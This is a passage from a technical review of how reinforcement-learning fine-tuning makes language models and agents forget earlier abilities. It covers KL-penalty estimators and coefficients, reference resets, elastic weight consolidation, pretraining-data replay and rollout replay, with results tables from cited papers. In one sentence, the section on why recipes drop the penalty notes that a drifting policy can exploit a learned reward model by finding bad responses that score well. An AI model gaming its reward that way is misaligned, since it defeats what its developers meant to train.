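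Small values of β cause another problem if the network can't represent the ideal mixture perfectly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as β shrinks, any small advantage in success rate eventually outweighs closeness to the reference. In the example above, suppose the best mixed policy the network can represent keeps A and B at a 3:1 ratio but fails 1% of the time, while a policy that uses only A fails 0.1% of the time. Their divergences from the reference are 0.86 and 1.20 nats, so the A-only policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.027, a range that includes many values developers use.

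*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for changing the reward term instead, because that term pushes the model toward fewer outcomes. It divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so outcomes no longer gain just from being common. The KL penalty then only has to keep the model near the reference. This is easy to apply when a program can list the possible outcomes, but the different methods a shopping agent uses are not labeled.

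### Estimating the penalty

Nobody can calculate the exact KL between two language models, because there are too many possible responses. Training programs estimate it from sampled tokens. With ρ as the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, the common estimators are:

K1 = −log ρ

K2 = ½ × (log ρ)²

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

In the earlier example, a model went from using two methods equally to using them 90% and 10% of the time. K1 is 0.59 for the common method and −1.61 for the rare one, while K3 is 0.14 and 2.39. Both estimators average 0.37 nats, the true KL. K2 averages only 0.28, so it is biased. K3 is never negative, and it usually varies less than K1 when the two models are similar.

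Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that a good estimate of the KL does not necessarily give the right gradient. Changing the weights affects an average over the model's own samples by changing both the value attached to each sample and which samples occur. If a developer adds the estimate to the loss, automatic differentiation captures only the effect on the values. For K1, that effect averages exactly zero, so the penalty only adds noise. K2 is a biased estimate of the KL, but it gives the right gradient for a single choice.

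The alternative is to subtract the KL estimate from the reward as a fixed number, so that RL makes low-KL responses more likely. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared both placements for the K1 and K3 estimators by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimator and place | Average effect on the weights | Training |
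|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct gradient of KL(policy \|\| reference) | Stable, with the best scores |
| K1 in the loss | None | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Biased gradient | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Gradient of the opposite KL at each token | Stable, with lower scores |

GRPO normally puts K3 in the loss. At each point in a response, this pushes the model to minimise KL(reference || policy), whereas the stated objective uses KL(policy || reference). The penalty can still fail to protect rare methods, because the responses come from the current policy. Once the shopping agent stops opening product pages, the penalty no longer compares the two models on those pages.

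With β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by an average of 19% in relative terms on college physics, chemistry and biology questions for the Qwen model, and by 6% on mathematics. For Llama, the gains were 4% on the science questions and 16% on mathematics. Correct gradients thus seem to help in general, but these results don't show that they help retention in particular. Higher values of β lowered scores on both kinds of test.

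In long responses, a KL loss that treats each token separately introduces another error, because it ignores how an early token affects the situations the model meets later and how much it diverges there. Tang and Munos correct this by penalizing each token for its own log-ratio and all later ones in the response. An agent's decision to skip a product page would then be penalized for the unusual behaviour that follows. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces noise in the KL estimate by averaging over the model's next-token probabilities at each step instead of using only the sampled token.

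Including K1 in the reward can cause a problem with standard GRPO. If all eight rollouts succeed, their rewards differ only by small amounts of KL, and normalisation makes these differences count as much as the difference between success and failure. The same happens with a small penalty for invalid actions. Subtracting the KL penalty after normalising the task reward avoids amplifying the KL differences.

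### Choosing β

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward and on whether the program sums or averages the KL over tokens. If a 500-token response diverges by 0.01 nats per token, its total KL is 5 nats. With β = 0.04, the penalty is 0.2 if the program sums over tokens and 0.0004 if it averages. Using β = 0.05 with a reward of 1 for success is equivalent to using β = 0.5 with a reward of 10, unless the algorithm rescales rewards.

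GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of rollouts. The difference in advantage between a success and a failure is therefore 2 when half the rollouts succeed and about 3 when one in eight does, so a fixed KL coefficient β restrains the model less on harder tasks. When all the rollouts succeed or all fail, the reward has no effect, and only a KL penalty in the loss still updates the model. The penalty then protects skills the model already had, but it also pulls the model back from skills it has just learned.

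Early work on RLHF adjusted β automatically. The developer chose a target KL, and a controller raised β when the measured KL was too high and lowered it when it was too low. In the version that Lambert describes:

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

Here e is the relative error, (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9, the error of 0.5 is cut to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. A hundred such updates would make β about seven times as large. The method makes runs easier to compare because they end up at about the same distance from the reference. Most developers now use a small fixed β or none. Open Instruct, the Allen Institute's training code, defaults to 0.05.

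The Bayesian reading explains what β does but gives little help in choosing its value, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why experiments disagree. Staying near a capable starting model preserves useful variety but lowers training accuracy somewhat, while staying near a weak one mostly preserves its mistakes. A developer can roughly tell which case applies by checking how often the starting model succeeds.

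In *PrAg-PO* (2026), GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.04) delayed the collapse of training on mathematics but reached substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. The paper attributes this to the penalty limiting exploration. For learned reward models, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that the penalty often has little advantage over stopping training once KL reaches a chosen limit. At the same KL, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the quality it was supposed to measure.

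Setting such a limit requires evidence about how much drift is harmful. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model to answer safely, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with a wide range of settings. Safety and helpfulness both fell as KL grew, and helpfulness dropped sharply at about 0.3 nats per token, which adds up to 150 nats over a 500-token response. Larger models lost less. The 0.3 figure comes from fine-tuning on one kind of problem, so it is better as a warning level than as a target for an agent.

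Sabbaghi and colleagues also changed the earlier stage of training to reduce the damage from later fine-tuning. Their method gives extra weight to low-reward responses, which favours a model that does reliably well over one with the same average but more failures. After further training on code, models trained on mathematics with this method scored 22% higher on a mathematics test than those trained with GRPO. A developer who releases a model for others to adapt cannot control the KL penalties they use, so such preparation may be the only protection available.

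### Changing the direction of the penalty

A natural response to disappearing methods is to penalise KL(reference || policy), usually called forward KL, instead. Tang and Munos give the optimum for this penalty as:

β × ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

Here λ is the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the shopping example with β = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.06 for failure, 0.71 for A and 0.24 for B. A is still three times as common as B, and the agent fails more often than under the usual penalty.

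Changing the direction of the KL penalty therefore does not by itself produce a more varied model. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that the reward, the reference model, β and the direction together define a target distribution, which may itself be narrow. They found that both directions tend to define narrow targets when β is small and rewards are equal. Their remedy, MARA, changes the target so that it explicitly includes several kinds of good response.

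The direction of the KL penalty matters more when methods earn different rewards or one has already become rare. If B earns 0.9 and β is 0.01, the optimal policy uses B about 1% of the time under forward KL and 0.0015% under the usual reverse KL. Forward KL also pulls on B's score in proportion to B's reference probability minus its current one, so the pull grows as B disappears. Forward KL requires samples from the reference model, but a developer can generate these once before training.

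Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used this approach in DPH-RL, the method they introduced in *The Choice of Divergence*. They sampled eight answers to each training question from the starting model. They put the questions it nearly always answered correctly into a preservation set and used the rest for ordinary RL with no KL penalty. On the preservation set, they trained the model to stay close to the starting model's correct answers, using either forward KL or Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. JS divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it is symmetric and never exceeds log 2.

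They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries for the Bird benchmark. The table gives the model's accuracy on Bird with one greedy attempt and with 16 attempts, its score on Spider, another database benchmark, with 16 attempts, and its average on six mathematics tests with 8 to 64 attempts.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
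| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without KL | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Usual KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

All the methods learned the new task about equally well, so the differences elsewhere are not due to some models having learned less. Compared with GRPO without KL, the usual penalty preserved more coverage on Bird but did worse on mathematics. A penalty computed only on database questions apparently did not protect performance on mathematics. DPH-RL's advantage was smaller when Li and colleagues trained on mathematics. Llama's average score when allowed many attempts fell from 55.1 to 51.8 with GRPO and to about 54 with either version of DPH-RL.

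The comparison changes more than the direction of the KL. DPH-RL also used stored answers, kept only the correct ones, and removed the penalty from hard questions. The forward version amounts to SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, and Li and colleagues describe it as rehearsal. A stricter test would use the same questions and the same division of the data for both directions.

Their results suggest that preserving a small part of the data can have a large effect. When they preserved only questions the model had answered correctly eight times out of eight, under 8% of the data, the JS version scored 87.2 on Spider with 16 attempts. Using every question for both purposes raised that to 90.3 but cut single-attempt accuracy on Bird to 57.4, below plain GRPO.

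### Resetting the reference

As training continues, a fixed reference can limit further improvement. Some developers replace it at intervals with a recent copy of the model, as in ProRL. The KL drops to zero at each reset, which gives the model room to change further. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with a KL penalty and training without one.

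Resets also stop the penalty from keeping the policy close to the original model. If each round of training reached its exact optimum, two rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(r/β) twice, which has the same effect as halving β. In the shopping example, five rounds with β = 0.5 would lead to the same policy as one round with β = 0.1. After many rounds, the reported KL stays low but is no longer a good measure of distance from the starting model.

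A developer who resets the reference should therefore keep the original checkpoint and continue to measure drift from it. Running retention tests before each reset also makes sense, because the new reference will include any damage the model already has. If the model has stopped reading product descriptions by then, the penalty will discourage it from starting again.

### Why many recipes drop the penalty

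DAPO and GSPO, two widely used variants of GRPO, have no KL penalty. DAPO allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, while GSPO applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens. Luo and colleagues say both omit the penalty to let the model learn more. Omitting it also saves the memory and computation needed to run a second model.

The KL penalty was originally used to keep the policy from exploiting a learned reward model. A reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data, so a policy that drifts far enough can find bad responses that score well. This matters less with verifiable rewards, because programs that check responses are harder to exploit this way. But these programs still don't reward the model for retaining unrelated knowledge.

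According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. When Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, it made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so their final recipe sets β to 0.

Another kind of drift, between the copy of the model that generates rollouts and the copy being trained, has become more urgent with agents. In large training systems, the copy that generates rollouts may be slightly older, or its probabilities may be calculated slightly differently. In TMax, instability increased in rollouts with more than 10 turns and was absent in those with fewer than 5. Newer methods therefore ignore tokens where the two copies' probabilities differ too much. One of them, DPPO, measures the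 difference by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two copies assign to the same event.

These methods keep each update reliable, but they don't stop the model from drifting away from its original behaviour. The copy that generates rollouts keeps receiving new weights, so it can stay close to the copy being trained while both move away from the starting model. A developer who replaces a reference penalty with one of these methods improves stability but loses a limit on total drift.

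A reference penalty can also stabilize training. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the number game Countdown, using rollouts from copies of the model that were 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training became unstable without a penalty but was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss at β = 0.005. They found similar results when they trained a larger model on mathematics.

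It is still unclear whether agents should be trained with a KL penalty. The laboratories' choices are good evidence that training can reach high rewards without one. They tell us little about retention, because a team can drop the penalty for speed and protect other abilities by other means, such as training on a wide mixture of tasks. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty usually made little difference to forgetting.

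### Forgetting over a sequence of tasks

Luo and colleagues offer an explanation for that small difference. The usual penalty compares the two models on prompts from the training task, but forgetting is a change in behavior on other prompts. A model could match its reference on every shopping request and still answer a medical question quite differently.

They tested this by training Qwen vision-language models on five tasks in turn: questions about medical images, finding the shortest route on a map, geometry problems, visual puzzles and financial charts. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five tasks, measured right after training on each task and again after the whole sequence. Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) is their own method.

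| Model and training | Right after each task | At the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO without KL | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4B, GRPO with β = 0.04 | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| 4B, GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| 4B, CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |
| 2B, GRPO without KL | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2B, GRPO with β = 0.04 | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |
| 2B, GSPO | 64.7 | 49.9 | 14.8 |
| 2B, CPO | 65.3 | 53.8 | 11.5 |

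Some losses were severe. With GSPO, the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on routes fell from 68.0% right after training to 20.6% at the end. An answer counted only if every step was correct, so small errors or a changed format could explain part of the drop.

Luo and colleagues' results are more favorable to the ordinary KL penalty than their conclusion, which is that it fails to reduce forgetting and makes learning harder. The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from forgetting by more than four points in both models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it reduced initial learning by less than a point, and final accuracy was higher. In the smaller model, it reduced learning by seven points, which outweighed the benefit. That reduction also explains some of the smaller drop, because the model had learned less that it could forget.

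They also prove a bound on forgetting. Let H be the maximum length of a response in tokens and B the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Let D be the average KL(old model || new model) per token, measured on the old task's prompts and on text written by the old model. Then:

change in average reward on the old task ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

The proof has three steps. First, if two models' probabilities for any set of responses differ by at most some amount, their average rewards differ by at most B times that amount. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, the largest difference in those probabilities is at most the square root of half the KL between the models. Third, the KL for a whole response is the sum of the KLs at each token, or H × D.

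The bound shows that staying close on old prompts is enough to prevent forgetting, but it is far too loose to set a practical limit. With responses of up to 2,048 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, D must be below about 0.0000024 nats to guarantee a loss of at most 5 points. Once the KL for a whole response reaches 2 nats, the bound no longer rules out a total loss of performance. In practice, models can drift much further and keep their abilities, because much of the change affects only wording.

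### Elastic weight consolidation and Continual Policy Optimization

Measuring D requires old prompts, which a developer may not have. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the old data with a record of how much each weight matters. It uses Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to a small change in a weight. For weight k:

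F(k) = average of ( change in log-probability of an output per unit change in weight k )²

The average covers outputs the old model gives on old prompts. For small changes, and ignoring interactions between weights, Fisher information gives an estimate of the KL on the old task:

KL(old || new) ≈ ½ × Σ F(k) × ( new weight k − old weight k )²

EWC adds a multiple of this sum to the loss for the new task. If one weight has a Fisher information of 4 and another 0.01, moving each by 0.1 adds penalties of 0.02 and 0.00005, respectively. Training on the new task can therefore change the second weight almost freely but has to keep the first close to its old value.

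The approximation is accurate only near the old weights. In a model with one weight that determines the chance of choosing A over B through a logistic function, the Fisher information is 0.25 when that chance is 50%. Moving the weight by 0.2 from there gives an estimated KL of 0.005, which is almost exactly right. Moving it by 2 gives an estimate of 0.50, while the true value is 0.43. In a large network, interactions between billions of weights can make the error much bigger.

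EWC still needs the old data once, to calculate the Fisher information, as well as extra computation and storage. CPO avoids this by using a rougher signal, the distance each weight moved while the model learned the old task. After each task, it adds the weights that moved furthest in each part of the network (2.5% of them in the larger models and 10% in the smallest) to a protected set. During later tasks, it applies a penalty proportional to the average absolute change in the protected weights.

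Luo and colleagues justify the substitution by proving that a weight's expected squared movement is proportional to its Fisher information times a factor that may vary between weights. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but they trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients and so tends to even out how far the weights move. The proof therefore only loosely motivates the method.

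The experiments give it better support. In the 4-billion-parameter model, protecting the weights that had moved most gave a final accuracy of 67.3%, while protecting randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, about the same as GSPO alone. The form of the penalty mattered nearly as much. Squaring the changes, as EWC does, reduced final accuracy to 57.4%. A squared penalty barely pulls back a weight that has moved only slightly, so many small movements can accumulate, whereas a penalty on absolute change pulls just as strongly however small the movement.

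CPO worked about as well in an 8-billion-parameter model, where accuracy fell by only 1.8 points between the two measurements, but it helped the 2-billion-parameter model much less. Luo and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times that of Shah and colleagues, and a lower rate might have reduced forgetting in all the RL runs.

The results most relevant to pretrained abilities are from 11 other image-and-text measures that were not part of the training. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.5 before training, 53.1 after GRPO, 50.9 after GSPO and 64.3 after CPO. Although CPO raised the average, it lowered the score on RealworldQA, a test about everyday scenes, from 68.2 to 49.4. The comparison doesn't include GRPO with a KL penalty, so we can't tell from it how well an ordinary penalty would have protected the same abilities.

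CPO was not designed to protect what a model knew before RL. The protected set is empty during the first task, so CPO would give no protection to a shopping agent trained in a single run. In later tasks, it protects the weights that earlier RL changed most, which may not be the ones that store pretrained facts. Luo and colleagues suggest that CPO's good scores on other tests come from useful skills that build up over the sequence of tasks when later training doesn't overwrite them.

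### Whether current-task KL predicts forgetting

These results seem to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that KL on the new task closely predicted forgetting, but that finding was about KL as a measurement, not as a penalty. Luo and colleagues describe the work as giving partial credit to GRPO's KL penalty, although Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one.

Both findings can be true. Old and new abilities share weights, so a large change in behaviour on shopping prompts often comes with changes elsewhere. But a nat of drift on shopping prompts may do more or less damage than a nat on legal questions, which would fit the weaker correlation that Chen and colleagues found across several tasks and models. A penalty can also weaken the link between KL on the training prompts and damage elsewhere, because it rewards the model for lowering that KL even if its weights keep changing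 in ways that affect other abilities.

Measuring KL on the new task takes little compute and helps compare training settings for that task, but it doesn't reliably show whether a particular ability has survived. To check that, a developer can collect a few hundred prompts that cover the abilities worth keeping, such as answering general questions, handling requests in other languages and recalling facts. The starting model answers them once, and the developer saves the answers and their probabilities. Scoring the same answers with each checkpoint gives an estimate of KL(starting || trained) on these prompts without generating new text.

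The KL penalty can also be applied to the same general prompts and left off the shopping tasks. This gives the agent room to learn the shopping tasks while discouraging it from changing its behavior on the general prompts. When it uses saved answers, this form of KL penalty is a kind of replay.

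## Replaying earlier data and limiting which weights change

Developers can replay saved answers to general prompts, pretraining text, successful rollouts from earlier in the run, or tasks the model has already mastered. These protect different abilities. Much of the evidence about how much to replay comes from supervised fine-tuning. Developers can also limit which weights change, for example by training only a small set of added weights, but there is less evidence that this prevents forgetting.

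### The pretraining term in InstructGPT

OpenAI met the problem in one of the first large RLHF projects. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned the pretrained model GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then trained it with RL against a reward model. People preferred the resulting InstructGPT models, but RL lowered scores on several tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and added a term to the RL objective to reduce it:

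objective = average of [ reward − β × log( policy / SFT model ) ] + γ × average of log( policy's probability of a pretraining text )

InstructGPT's RL objective combines the usual KL-penalized reward with the pretraining objective, which is applied to random samples of GPT-3's original training data. The final models used a KL coefficient of β = 0.02 and a pretraining coefficient of γ = 27.8, with eight pretraining examples for every RL episode.

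The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and DROP tests reasoning about numbers in a passage.

| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | RL only | RL with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
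| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The term recovered all of the loss on HellaSwag and about 70% of the loss on translation. On DROP without worked examples, it recovered only 2 of 14 points, leaving the final model 12 points behind GPT-3. With examples in the prompt, the gap was 2 points. Most of the 12-point gap was probably suppression, since the model could still do the task when the prompt showed it what kind of answer to give.

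The pretraining term also undid some of RL's improvements. On TruthfulQA, with a prompt telling the model to answer only if certain, 94% of answers were true after RL alone and 61% after RL with the term, compared with 44% for GPT-3. Web text contains many of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about, so training on it again may have brought some of them back. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the drop was much smaller, from 76% to 71%.

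Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining term. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they used pretrained GPT-3 as the reference and raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its normal value. The reward fell significantly, but the declines on SQuAD and DROP remained. Setting γ to 20 or more reversed both declines. This fits Luo and colleagues' later explanation for the weakness of KL penalties, because the penalty compared the two models only on customers' prompts, while the pretraining term covered a much wider range of text.

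### How much pretraining data is enough

Later work on fine-tuning suggests that a tiny amount of old data can be enough to limit forgetting. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including emails, legal documents and mathematics. They replaced between 0% and 5% of the fine-tuning data with pretraining data. Replacing 1% prevented most of the forgetting and hardly affected performance on the new text.

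They measured forgetting as the rise in next-token loss on pretraining text and fitted it with this formula:

rise in loss = A × Dᵇ / ( (1 + B × p) × N )ᵃ + E

D is the number of different fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, p is the share of pretraining data, and the other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of fine-tuning data and decreases with model size. Replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model larger by a factor of 1 + B × p would.

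The benefit of replay depends heavily on the new material. For mathematics, B is 9,135 and the exponent a is 0.74, so 1% of pretraining data divides the first term of the formula by about 28. For Wikipedia, B is 287 and a is 0.53, so the same 1% only halves it. Mathematics was further from the pretraining data and caused more forgetting, so there was more for replay to prevent. The constant E, about 0.05, remains even if all the data come from pretraining. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to restarting training at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with.

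The figure of 1% may not apply to RL. These models were small and learned by predicting text, and a low loss on web pages doesn't guarantee that a model can still recall a particular fact. For InstructGPT, which was trained with RL, Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on pretraining text still often rose during training when they used four pretraining examples per RL episode, so they settled on eight. In Bethune's experiments, 1% of the data also supplied about 1% of the training signal, but in RL the replay term has its own coefficient, so the share of old examples doesn't determine how strongly they affect the weights.

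Replay can even improve performance on the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) fine-tuned small models on mathematics, code or instructions while mixing in general web text. The best mixture matched the performance expected from ordinary fine-tuning on up to 1.87 times as much new data. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on human demonstrations of web navigation. Its accuracy was 32.9% without replay, and mixing in general instruction-following data improved it by up to 4.5%. This helped more than adding demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset.

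Kotha and Liang suggest that replay steadies the first few steps of fine-tuning and makes a model less likely to overfit a small dataset. The effect on overfitting may be weaker in RL, where the model keeps producing new responses. They found that replay helped most when pretraining had included little of the new material. They measured only performance on the new task, so their experiments support using replay to learn from scarce demonstrations but don't show that it helps a model retain facts.

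*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from RL training of vision-language models. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on reasoning rewards lowered its performance on a perception task by 7%. The paper's method, RECAP, mixes general data into the RL run. Some of these data have their own reward, such as how accurately the model locates an object in an image, and others are ordinary SFT examples. With RECAP, perception improved by 2% instead.

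RECAP also adjusts the weight of each objective during training:

priority = previous average loss / current average loss + instability

weight ∝ exp( priority / 5 )

Instability is the recent variation in the loss relative to its average. The reweighting is meant to spend less effort on objectives the model has already learned, such as using the right answer format. But it changes the weights only modestly and is not well suited to catching forgetting. An objective whose loss has halved between one period and the next gets a weight about 28% higher than a stable objective's, while one whose loss has doubled, because the model is losing the ability, gets a weight about 5% lower. The formula also gives the same weight to a skill the model has mastered and one on which it is stuck. The general data may therefore matter more than the reweighting, and a developer could start with fixed weights.

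### A fixed dataset that keeps shifting

General data protect abilities outside the training task. RL can also make a model forget how to solve the training tasks, even if the developer draws them at random from the same dataset throughout. Shen and colleagues call this endogenous forgetting because it results from data changes caused by the training process, not by a switch to new tasks.

The data change in two ways. GRPO learns only from groups of responses that contain both successes and failures, so the set of tasks that affect the model changes as its abilities change. A hard task may have little effect at first, the most effect when the model solves it about half the time, and almost none once the model has mastered it. The responses also change, because the model writes them. If it switches from one way of solving a task to another, training stops reinforcing the old way.

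To test whether this order matters, Shen and colleagues saved every response with a positive advantage from GRPO runs on logic puzzles, mathematics and programming. They then used SFT to train two copies of the original model on these responses, one in the order the RL run had produced them and the other in random order. The training was otherwise identical.

The random order caused less forgetting in all six combinations of task and model. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, it reduced unrecovered loss (the average fall from each problem's best success rate) from 7.9 points to 3.6 and raised pass@64 from 51.9% to 59.4%. Random order gave higher pass@64 in five of the six cases and higher pass@1 in four. The original order led to higher peak success rates in every case, but the model then lost more of its gains.

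The loss of training signal from mastered tasks can't fully explain why models forget them. When Shen and colleagues added the responses from groups in which every attempt had succeeded, the original order still caused more forgetting in all six cases. The test shows that order alone can cause forgetting, but not how much of the forgetting in a real RL run comes from order, because SFT on saved responses has no negative examples and doesn't respond to the model's mistakes.

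### Replaying successful rollouts

A developer can't shuffle an RL run, because the later responses don't exist yet. Replay is the practical substitute. Shen and colleagues store each successful response and add a term to the objective:

objective = GRPO objective + λ × average log-probability per token of replayed successes

This is SFT on the model's own past successes, with λ set to 0.1. The choice of responses favours tasks the model rarely solves:

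priority = ( 1 − latest observed success rate ) × cooldown

The cooldown drops to zero when a task is replayed and climbs back to 1 over one pass through the training data. Suppose the buffer contains three shopping tasks. In its latest eight attempts at each task, the agent solved the sneaker task seven times and the blackout-shade and lamp tasks once each. The sneaker and shade tasks have never been replayed, but the lamp task was replayed a quarter of a pass ago. The priorities are 0.125 for the sneaker task, 0.875 for the shade task and 0.219 for the lamp task, so their chances of being replayed next are 10%, 72% and 18%. The program then picks one of the chosen task's stored successes at random.

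The table compares ordinary GRPO with GRPO plus replay, both trained for the same number of steps. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@64, in percent.

| Task and model | Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5, 76.4 | 93.4, 98.0 | 96.6, 100.0 |
| Cryptarithm, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.4, 22.4 | 31.8, 31.8 | 58.6, 59.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.5, 63.6 | 23.1, 54.0 | 25.5, 62.7 |
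| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 12.3, 60.2 | 19.7, 42.7 | 19.9, 57.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 23.7, 77.3 | 34.4, 68.8 | 41.3, 75.5 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 32.2, 84.8 | 63.0, 70.3 | 65.2, 83.7 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.4, 85.8 | 66.7, 80.0 | 67.0, 83.5 |
| Programming, Llama-3.2-3B | 23.8, 80.8 | 60.5, 69.8 | 59.6, 77.9 |

Replay helped the 8-billion-parameter model most clearly on mathematics, where it cut unrecovered loss from 17.5 points to 4.5. It also reduced the model's attained gain from 28.2 points to 22.1, but the model kept far more of it and finished 6.9 points higher than without replay.

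Replay did not always help on single attempts. Pass@1 fell by 0.9 points for Llama on programming and barely changed for Llama on mathematics or Qwen2.5 on programming. Replay raised pass@64 in all eight cases, but in the six mathematics and programming cases, pass@64 remained slightly below the starting model's. Replay therefore prevented most of the loss of coverage in these two domains but did not expand the set of problems the models could solve.

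Forgetting can stop learning altogether, as it did on cryptarithms, puzzles in which each letter in an addition stands for a digit. Ordinary GRPO stopped improving within about 150 steps. By the end, its pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8%, so the model solved each test puzzle either every time or never. Almost no training puzzle then produced a group with both correct and incorrect answers, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. Replay could still train the model on old successes that it had stopped producing, and the model became able to solve some of the puzzles again.

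This failure barely showed up in unrecovered loss, which was only 0.2 points for ordinary GRPO and 1.7 with replay. A fall in a puzzle's success rate from 1% to zero counts as a loss of only one point on that puzzle, although RL may never find the solution again. Pass@64 and the share of mixed groups would have been better warning signs.

Shen and colleagues also compared replay with KL penalties of 0.001 and 0.01. On mathematics, both penalties reduced how much the model learned, and the model still forgot more than it did with replay. On programming, where the starting model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, the stronger penalty preserved most of that ability but sharply limited the gains. Replay can also protect a skill that the model learns during the run, beginning after the first success, which a penalty towards the starting model can't do.

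Replay also allowed faster training. On mathematics, ordinary GRPO collapsed at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶, and a KL penalty didn't reliably prevent it. With replay, training remained stable at both rates. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with replay reached ordinary GRPO's final pass@1 about 3,300 gradient steps sooner.

Another idea was to compare each reward with the average of the last 64 or 128 rewards for the same task instead of the current group's average. Then a group in which every attempt fails still produces an update if the model used to succeed at the task. On programming, this improved pass@1 but led to more forgetting and lower pass@64 than replay did. When every attempt fails, the update makes the failed responses less likely but provides no correct response to learn from.

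All of these tests used the same kinds of problem as the training data, so they show only that replay can preserve a model's ability to do the tasks it is training on, including any ability it gained in pretraining. They don't show whether replaying shopping trips would help the agent remember unrelated facts, such as who was president in 2006.

### Reviewing mastered tasks

One gap in the priority rule is that a task the model solves on every attempt has a priority of zero, which normally stays zero until the task comes up again in ordinary training. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on these tasks. Its method, ReMind, puts a quarter of newly mastered tasks in a queue. At every fifth training step, tasks from the queue replace 10% of the batch, or about 2% of all training tasks. The model makes new attempts at them instead of training on old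 ones. If all the attempts succeed, the task leaves the queue. If any fail, the attempts usually provide a learning signal again, and the task goes to the back of the queue.

Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, averaged 57.9% accuracy over eight tests before training, 60.3% after GRPO and 64.1% after GRPO with ReMind. The best method that replayed stored rollouts reached 62.0%. Reviewing 1% of tasks helped, and increasing the share from 2% to 4% or 10% brought no further improvement.

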